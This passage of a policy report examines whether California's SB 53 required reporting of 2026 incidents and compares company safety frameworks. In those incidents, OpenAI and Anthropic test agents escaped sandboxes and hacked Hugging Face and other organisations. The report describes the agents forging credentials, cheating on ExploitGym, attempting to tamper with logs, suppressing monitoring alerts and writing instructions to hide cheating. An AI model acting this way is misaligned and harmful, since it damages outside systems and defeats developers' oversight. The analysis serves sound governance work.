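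Other proposals would bring the government in earlier. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) draws on American rules for civil aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research. It would have AI providers define in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. A forum post, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, recommends immediate escalation when someone steals weights or a developer loses control, before anyone has confirmed harm, on the grounds that there is little time to intervene and no single organisation can see the whole danger. California counts these two events as critical safety incidents only if they cause harm.

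False alarms seem much less of a concern for stolen weights than for misbehaving agents. A company that finds its weights on someone else's server knows that something serious has happened, and this should be rare enough that reporting it would be little burden. A rule on loss of control needs more careful drafting, because without a harm condition it could cover every agent that opened a forbidden folder. The rule could require a report when an agent gains unauthorised access to a system outside the company. Engineers can check whether that happened, and it would exclude most trivial cases.

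Even then, the number of reports might be manageable. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Two officials could read 80 one-page reports in a few days, though they couldn't investigate them all. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), Newsom had already asked in his September order for a definition that includes loss-of-control incidents, and his expert panel has since recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour limit.

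More reports would make triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, much more important. Ziosi and her co-authors list it among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents, which they expect to become more frequent and more consequential. At present the Act removes most of the need for triage by excluding less serious events from reporting. It sets no deadline for Cal OES to review a report and no order of priority. With a lower threshold, officials would need to call a company the same day about stolen weights or an escaped agent still outside its control, while an escape that staff contained within minutes could wait for the yearly report.

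## Did the 2026 escapes of AI agents have to be reported?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. SB 53 probably didn't require the companies to report most of these incidents, because they caused no known death or injury, and nothing public suggests damage near $1 billion. The main doubt is whether the rule on deception covers two of OpenAI's incidents. No court or agency appears to have ruled on this, so the classifications below are this report's own analysis.

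### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability in sandboxes, isolated computers where a model can act without affecting anything outside. In July 2026 it was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

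The agents were looking for answers to the test. It included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they turned an internal software service into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents using the board between 7 and 13 July.

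In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five data sets that seemed related to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of one of its research clusters.

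OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents that were communicating and moving through the network during an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the software service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

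The outside review can't show how serious those failures were because, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The public has to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of the signs in May and June.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The runs affected three organisations, and the earliest was in April.

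Claude had been working on exercises in which it had to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. Anthropic told it that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, it did. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the system was real and carried on.
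- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had considered whether it was on the real internet but talked itself out of the idea.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic says that no model tried to escape, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for how Claude reached the internet, since the connection was already open. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which in all four of its runs kept attacking a company it had identified as real.

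### Other incidents at OpenAI

More cases became public in the autumn. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked or gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint names Australian government websites among the targets. These allegations remain unproven.

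On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, according to the complaint, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

Early in October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), citing the Attorney General's complaint. This did not necessarily affect anyone outside the company, but it may be the incident closest to what SB 53 requires companies to report.

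### Why most of the incidents fall outside the rule

The table sets the main incidents against the four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Incident | Access to weights that leads to injury | Catastrophic risk that materialises | Loss of control that causes injury | Deception of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No known injury | Probably not | Control lost, but no known injury | Arguable |
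| Claude breaches three organisations | No known injury | Probably not | Control arguably lost, but no known injury | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's agents allegedly access Australian government sites | No known injury | Probably not | Control apparently lost, but no known injury | Too little is public |
| OpenAI's agents fill a German wiki | No known injury | No | Control arguably lost, but no known injury | Weak case |
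| OpenAI's internal agents interfere with monitoring | No known injury | No | No known injury | Strongest case, if they did it during ordinary work |

The attack on Hugging Face was a loss of control in any ordinary sense, since OpenAI neither directed the agents nor knew what they were doing. But under California's rules, a loss of control counts only if it injures someone. A leak of medical records could greatly distress patients, but distress is not bodily injury as the term is usually understood.

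The rule on catastrophic risk is a little more open to argument. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a model is doing one of certain things, which include carrying out a cyberattack without supervision, as the agents did at Hugging Face. They also showed that they could change parts of its computing infrastructure. The Attorney General could argue that such access to a widely used platform created a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage, and that some harm followed. But on the narrower and more natural reading of the rule, the risk never materialised because the large loss never happened.

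These rules apply only to frontier models. OpenAI's research model probably qualifies, because OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models.

### Were the agents deceiving their developers?

The rule on deception does not require an injury. Whether these incidents had to be reported under it depends on whether the agents used deception against the developer's controls or monitoring, whether the exception for tests applies, and whether catastrophic risk materially increased.

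The evidence of deception in the attack on Hugging Face is mixed. The agents forged administrator credentials for OpenAI's internal software service, which is a way of deceiving a security control. According to Greenblatt, they also found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheat, including by trying to tamper with logs.

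OpenAI could answer that a scoring program is neither a control nor a monitor, so an agent that fools it is only cheating on a test. The forged credentials are harder to explain, but OpenAI could say that they deceived software, not the company. It could add that the agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, where anyone at OpenAI could have read them. Some noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe. If so, the agents didn't need to deceive OpenAI to go unnoticed, because it wasn't watching them closely enough.

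If the rule covered only deception of human beings, it would hardly ever apply, because companies control their models mostly through software. Courts have to read the Act liberally, so they would probably treat a forged credential as a deceptive technique.

OpenAI has also stressed that the models meant no harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, seemed to agree, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This may not help OpenAI much, because under SB 53 the purpose of the deception matters and malice isn't required. An agent that forges a credential to get past a security control is subverting that control, even if its only goal is a better test score.

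The exception for tests probably doesn't protect OpenAI either. OpenAI could argue that ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, invites deception because hackers routinely use false credentials. But the test invited attacks on the assigned targets, not on OpenAI's own controls. Some of the earlier escapes happened in training runs, which weren't evaluations.

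The remaining question is whether the attack revealed a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said its models could now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody had directed. It would be awkward for the company to then argue that the attack revealed no such increase. Fortune (2026) gives another reason to think the risk had grown. In February OpenAI had said that one of its models didn't need certain safeguards because the model hadn't shown that it could operate independently over long periods, but the agents in July reportedly did so for days.

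OpenAI's best reply is that its agents took credentials and a limited amount of data from a technology company, which falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. This is a serious argument, and a court could accept it. OpenAI could also say that the attack revealed little about the models people actually use, because it depended on safeguards being switched off. That argument is weak because SB 53 also covers risks from a model's development and internal use.

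The October disclosure is almost the reverse of July's. The deception is clearer, because suppressing an alert hides an event from the developer. OpenAI was using the agents internally, and the exception for tests wouldn't apply unless OpenAI discovered the problem by testing for it. The increase in risk is also easier to explain. Suppose a monitor flags 95 of every 100 harmful actions, and agents learn to suppress 60 of those alerts. Staff would then miss 65 harmful actions instead of 5, even though the model is no better at hacking or biology.

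However, the Associated Press reports only that the agents "were able to" interfere. If OpenAI's staff discovered that this was possible before any agent did it, no incident occurred. Openly switching off a monitor would not count as deception. The interference would be reportable if agents had hidden dangerous activity from OpenAI during ordinary work, but probably not if they had silenced a noisy alert about a failed download.

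The other incidents have less to do with deception. Anthropic misinformed Claude about its internet access, but there is no sign that Claude misled Anthropic. Mythos 5 created accounts and disguised malicious code, but this deceived outsiders rather than Anthropic.

Smaller cases of deception may not have to be reported because of the last condition. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that, during training, wrote unauthorised instructions for an agent to ignore OpenAI's rules and hide its cheating. That looks like deception of the developer outside a test. OpenAI could still decline to report it to the state by arguing that cheating on one task doesn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. It is unclear whether a company must consider a series of such events together, even if 50 of them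 would worry any reasonable safety team.

### What the companies told the state

Anthropic's post names the outsiders it notified: Irregular, the affected organisations and the team that runs the public software registry. It doesn't mention Cal OES. OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions contact with Hugging Face and other affected companies, but not with any state agency. Either company may still have filed a report without saying so, since reports are confidential and neither had to tell the public about one.

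A company that is unsure whether an incident qualifies has some reason not to report it. To report a case of deception, it would have to state that its own model had shown materially increased catastrophic risk, possibly in the same month that it was telling customers the model was safe.

State officials have given only indirect signs of how they read the rule. In his September order, Newsom sought wider reporting that would cover the recent hackings, according to Jefferson Public Radio. This suggests he didn't think the existing rule clearly covered them. But the order doesn't interpret the Act and wouldn't bind a court.

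The Attorney General's complaint comes closer to the statutory wording. It accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as quoted by Associated Press, which would satisfy much of the fourth definition if it happened outside a suitable test. It also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators details of all its loss-of-control incidents, of which it had admitted more than 80. Cal OES can share incident reports with other state agencies, so if it had received a report on each incident, the Attorney General could presumably have got at least the basic facts from Cal OES. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem.

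### From discovery to disclosure

| Event | When the company knew | When it told the public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 21 July | 1 day |
| First unauthorised internet access at OpenAI | An internal team saw it in late May | By 26 August | Up to 3 months |
| Claude's three breaches, from April | Anthropic identified all three on 24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
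| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, spring | Reportedly weeks before disclosure | 5 September, a day after outside researchers | Weeks |

OpenAI published its first notice about its part in the attack on Hugging Face the day after it discovered its involvement (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

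If the attack was a critical safety incident that OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a report to Cal OES was due by 4 August. OpenAI might argue that the deadline was later because the evidence of deception emerged only from its investigation. The Attorney General might argue that it was earlier, since responders knew by 27 June that agents in an ExploitGym run were communicating and moving through the network in ways OpenAI hadn't intended. Counting 15 days from then gives a deadline of 12 July, when agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The Attorney General would have to show that the June events were reportable even though they hadn't yet affected Hugging Face.

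The date also depends on whose knowledge counts as discovery. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board in early July, more than a month after an internal team saw an agent using it.

OpenAI's handling of the wiki is harder to defend. Its officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting carried by The Business Times. OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The European Union's code of practice might not have required a report either. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents doesn't fit cleanly into either category.

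### OpenAI's voluntary disclosure framework

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for telling the public about such incidents, along with reports on six earlier ones. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. But The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of them to October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI reported it.

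Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate and decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks with different deadlines. The table compares the framework with SB 53.

| | OpenAI's framework | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints | Four kinds of critical safety incident |
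| Whether someone must have come to harm | No | Yes, except for deception |
| Who gets the report | The public | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Deadline for simple cases | 6 business days | 15 days from discovery |
| Deadline for cases that need minor investigation | 12 business days | 15 days from discovery |
| Deadline for complex cases | None | 15 days from discovery, plus an urgent warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
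| Who decides whether to report | OpenAI | The company at first, and a court if the Attorney General sues |

The framework covers many incidents that SB 53 doesn't. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that was asked for earnings figures, searched for them using other people's exposed credentials without permission, and then made the figures up. The incident hurt nobody and didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe, so OpenAI apparently had no duty to report it to the state. It is still useful to know that a model will do this during routine office work. Future reports are to cover what happened, any harm and how OpenAI found out, which is more than Cal OES has to ask for.

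The framework is weakest for the most serious cases. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have gone into the track for large investigations, the only one with no deadline. A company may have good reason to delay some details, since a victim may need time to repair the flaw that let the agents in. But it can announce the incident before explaining it, as OpenAI did in July, when it published a short notice within a day and the technical report 36 days later. OpenAI could have promised to do the same for every complex case.

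The framework also still lets OpenAI staff decide which incidents are serious enough to make public. The wiki episode stayed private because staff judged that it wasn't serious enough. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public by the time of the lawsuit in November, about a third of the number it had admitted to investigators. OpenAI said in September that the first six reports didn't measure how often its models misbehave.

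The framework is voluntary, and missing one of its deadlines would not in itself violate SB 53. OpenAI covers critical safety incidents in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the Act and must follow. That document has a section on detecting, investigating and externally reporting these incidents. If OpenAI moved the new deadlines into it, the Attorney General could enforce them.

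OpenAI said it hoped other developers would adopt similar standards, and that the industry had no common framework with explicit rules on what to disclose. OpenAI is also working on ways to report incidents to the federal government. In its July post, Anthropic made promises about its own three cases, including a redacted transcript within a week and talks with METR about an independent review, but it set no schedule for future incidents. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have all disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. Nearly all of Anthropic's delay came before it discovered its incidents, so a publication deadline would have made little difference. To disclose them much sooner, its staff would have had to read the test transcripts in April.

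## How have companies put the duties into practice?

Several of the companies that SB 53 is likely to cover already had a safety policy when the law took effect. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. These companies could turn their existing policy into the binding framework, or write a new document for the law and keep the old policy voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote new documents, while Google seems to use one document for both purposes.

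### Documents and dates

| Company | Framework for California | Voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 (OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026) |
| Google | Apparently the Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | The same document |

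Anthropic published its framework less than two weeks before the Act took effect. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI (2026) announced its framework almost five months after the Act took effect.

OpenAI wasn't necessarily late, because the Act lets a company use an older policy if it covers all ten topics. The policy doesn't need a particular title or any mention of California. Fortune reported that when a watchdog accused OpenAI in February of breaking the law, the dispute was partly about wording in the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI called ambiguous. This suggests that OpenAI was relying on the framework at the time.

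OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. But the Act also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, and models that evade control. OpenAI could argue that the Act let it decide which of these risks needed a threshold. The May framework covers them all, so this gap matters only for the first five months.

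It is harder to tell how Google has put the duties into practice. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions SB 53 only in a footnote that links to Anthropic's page about its compliance. But some of the framework's wording is close to the Act's, including a test for when Google has made a "substantial modification" to a model. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, concludes that Google doesn't appear to have a separate compliance document.

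If that's right, two details of the April update matter. Version 3.1 was the first with its own section on governance, one of the ten topics, so Google had no such section for the first three and a half months of the Act. Google also issued no press release with the update, though it had issued one with every earlier version. The only explanation in the document is a short list of changes, most of them without reasons. For example, Google merged its risk categories for misalignment and AI research, and the GovAI post offers only a guess at the reason. The Act requires a justification for any material change to a framework, and the list looks too thin to serve as one.

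### How the frameworks compare

| | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Google's Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and for loss of control | "Critical" levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research, with lower "tracked" levels for CBRN weapons and for stealth |
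| Who decides on release | No one named; OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework | "The appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't identify |
| Who oversees compliance | The subsidiary OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible, with legal and compliance reviews; a board committee sees material updates | Legal, compliance and safety reviews; unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates |
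| Incidents | A separate response plan covers detection, severity, investigation and the duty to report | Google says it learns from monitoring after release, but describes no procedure |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI "may" use them | Google involves outside experts "as needed" |

Anthropic says its framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and that it also sorts models into tiers. The company makes a firmer commitment to outside review than the other two, but does so in its voluntary policy, where it promises to seek external review of its Risk Reports (published assessments of the overall risk from its models) under certain conditions.

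OpenAI's example of severe harm doesn't fully match the Act's threshold. The example is a risk of "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage, but the Act counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An attack that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would therefore meet the Act's test but not fit OpenAI's example. A court would probably treat this as loose drafting, because OpenAI also states that the framework covers catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. But an employee who relied on the example alone would set the threshold too high.

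Google gives no figures. Its critical level for CBRN weapons covers "severe" harm, and the tracked level it added in April covers harm that is "significant but not severe". The lower level probably brings Google closer to the Act's minimum of just over 50 casualties, but outsiders can't tell where either level begins.

The gap between OpenAI and Google is wider on incidents. OpenAI lists the ways it might learn of one, including automated monitoring, employee reports and calls from the press. Staff then judge how severe it is, investigate the cause, and check whether the law requires a report. Google mentions incidents mostly as something it learns from. It may well have a good response plan that it doesn't publish, but the Act requires the published framework to describe how the company responds.

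Google handles updated models better. It compares each new version with the last fully assessed one, and repeats the assessment if the new version has meaningful extra capabilities that could undermine the case for its safety. This should catch a model that becomes much more capable through many small updates.

OpenAI makes more commitments for the European Union than for California. For the EU, it gives the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of risk and promises to write a remediation plan if it finds that it hasn't followed the EU's Code of Practice. For California, it says only which subsidiary is responsible. SB 53 doesn't require a promise about remediation, which is presumably why OpenAI doesn't make one.

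### From test result to release at OpenAI

The first four steps of OpenAI's process, listed below, are in its California framework, and the last is in its Preparedness Framework.

1. Before a release, staff run evaluations with scores set in advance that signal when a model may have reached a new risk tier.
2. They weigh other evidence too, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. OpenAI calls the final judgment "holistic", so a single score doesn't settle it.
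3. They add safeguards and estimate how much risk remains.
4. They write down why that risk is acceptable and what could later make it unacceptable. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, makes a recommendation.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees the decision.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. Before confirming that Astra had these capabilities, OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and kept many of the model's workloads paused until they met stricter security rules. By 1 September, it had run more evaluations and decided that Astra did meet the critical threshold.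 It released the model two days later with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI makes one firm promise about release in its California framework. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy it until added safeguards bring the risk down to that level. The Attorney General could enforce that promise but would have trouble proving a breach, because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable.

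If the advisory group recommends delaying a launch, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the chief executive to reject that advice and the board committee to review the decision. The company's California framework doesn't describe this arrangement. The committee's power to halt a release comes from a third document, OpenAI's memorandum with the Attorney General, so the strongest check in the process doesn't depend on SB 53.

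### From test result to release at Google

Google runs "early warning evaluations" before the first outside release of a new frontier model. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, so that staff notice when a model is getting close. If a model crosses the alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan, which normally means adding safeguards.

The plan may also be to change the alert threshold, if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but a company under pressure to launch could also respond to a warning by making it harder to trigger. The framework doesn't require Google to announce such a change.

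Google staff assess the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. For a model at a critical level, they must also write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the company has reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. The unnamed governance function reads this material, and Google releases the model only if that body finds the risk acceptable.

On paper, this is stricter than OpenAI's process in one respect, because Google makes approval a condition of release and the safety case part of that approval. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google for leaving out who makes which decision, who can block a deployment, and what happens when internal teams disagree. Google's framework would allow the governance function to be either a committee of independent-minded safety experts or a single executive with a sales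 target.

Google also lets its staff consider rival models when deciding whether to release one of its own. If another company has already released a model with similar capabilities and weaker safeguards, Google's release adds less risk, so Google may approve it more readily. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, but repeated use could lower standards across the industry, because each company could point to the least careful of the others.

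The Act's exclusion for public information requires a source "other than a foundation model" (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), so it doesn't cover information available only from a rival's chatbot. Google can probably still compare its models with rivals' when it decides how much risk to accept, since the Act leaves that decision to companies, but it couldn't use the comparison to leave the risk out of its assessment.

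Companies also differ in how they treat internal use. Google requires approval before "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research or building security systems, if a model has reached the levels for stealth or automated research. For weapons and cyberattacks, it requires safeguards only before outside release, and it says background checks and access limits are enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model. That may be too optimistic, but Google at least addresses the danger, while OpenAI's framework doesn't clearly do so.

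### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an independent study of what such frameworks commit companies to, scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them, and governs the whole process. They come from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

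Such a score doesn't measure compliance with SB 53. A company could satisfy the Act but score badly in the study because it described a lax approach to each of the ten topics, and a company with a very high score could violate the Act by leaving out how it decides when a changed model needs a new report. The study also dates from December 2025, before OpenAI published its compliance framework and Google made its April update.

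Scoring the frameworks against the statute would be simpler but much less informative, because the score would mostly show whether a company had described each topic. By that measure, OpenAI's framework looks weakest on deciding when a modified model needs a new report, and Google's looks weakest on incidents. Both frameworks name a governance process but give little detail about the people in it.

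### Why keep two documents?

Anthropic explained its choice when it published the compliance framework. It said the framework would meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond or differed from the law. OpenAI gives a similar reason, which is that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the statute and doesn't depend on a legal compute threshold.

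There is a decent argument for keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the document the law requires. The EU and California use different definitions, and a legal document has to follow them even where a safety team would choose others. Companies may also promise more in a policy they can't be fined for breaking.

The GovAI post nonetheless argues that the separation was unnecessary, and tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to copy it. Google's document gives some support to both sides. It shows that a company can put everything in one place, but it also relies heavily on phrases such as "where appropriate" and "may", as one would expect from a company that thought a court might read them.

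The split between voluntary policies and binding frameworks matters most for enforcement, because the Attorney General can sue directly over a broken promise only if it is in the binding framework. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework had committed it to pause development when a model reached the Critical level, so that it could work out further safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for the first time. Its California framework has a cyber tier described almost identically to Critical, but it doesn't require a pause when a model reaches that tier. If OpenAI had carried on training as normal, it would have broken the voluntary policy but probably not the binding one.

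The Attorney General could reply by pointing to OpenAI's statement in the California framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The Attorney General could also point out that OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of its release decisions, and a court might treat that appendix as part of the binding framework. OpenAI would answer that it was only telling readers where to find more information, which seems the more natural reading of a single cross-reference.

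The other reply relies on the ban on false statements. A company that publicly says it follows its voluntary policy, knowing that it doesn't, could be breaking the law whichever document contains the promise. This would be harder to prove than a breach of the framework itself, because the company could argue that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### Anthropic's February rewrite

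Anthropic tested the distinction within two months of the Act taking effect. Its old Responsible Scaling Policy matched each level of capability with safety and security measures that would keep the risk acceptable. As Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the measures for that level were ready.

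Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also added the regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security, alignment and safeguards against which Anthropic will grade itself.

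In December Anthropic praised SB 53 because companies' safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable", or as competition grew. Nine weeks later the company gave up one of its best-known commitments, the pledge to pause, partly because of competition. It did so openly, but not because of SB 53. The law applies to the Frontier Compliance Framework, and Anthropic's description of that framework doesn't mention a pledge to pause. If the pledge was only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic had no legal duty to announce or justify the change.

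Anthropic published the new version on the day it took effect, with an explanation. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a short news item, reports that the company said the capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. The public got no warning before the change, but Anthropic still published sooner than SB 53 would have required, since the Act would have allowed up to 30 days afterwards.

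A single binding document would have made a difference before 24 February. Suppose Anthropic had reached a capability level in January 2026 without the required safeguards and kept training. If its pledge not to do so had been in its California framework, the Attorney General could have sued over the breach. Because the pledge was outside the framework, the state would have needed to find a misleading statement. After 24 February, the pledge's location seems to make no difference, because the Act lets a company drop a promise if it publishes the change and gives an honest reason.

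The rewrite may not have made the world less safe, since a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival takes the lead. Google reasons similarly. It recommends very strong security for a model that could replace any of its AI research teams, but insists that the whole field must adopt it. But every leading company can make this argument at once, and then none of them pauses. Anthropic's old pledge was valuable because it didn't depend on what others did. The new condition also depends on Anthropic's own judgment of how far ahead it is.

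### OpenAI's rules after the summer

OpenAI changed its internal rules a good deal after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Before July it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs, and it didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for the company's more capable models, and announced stronger isolation for any system that runs code written by a model. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it did part of this work. According to Fortune, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent.

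OpenAI's monitoring now includes a rule about who must act. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. If it identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, on-call staff received a genuine warning and advised that the run didn't need to stop.

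The new rule may have failed within weeks, since the training run of 20 September allegedly continued for about two hours after OpenAI detected the agent's escape. If that is accurate and the alert was of the most serious kind, the teams should have stopped the run more than an hour earlier. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed for the model use it covers, so a company in a hurry has a reason to cut it.

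In September OpenAI moved some of its safety review from release to training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This goes beyond Google's rule, which requires a safety case before release or high-risk internal use. However, OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn its guidelines into rules.

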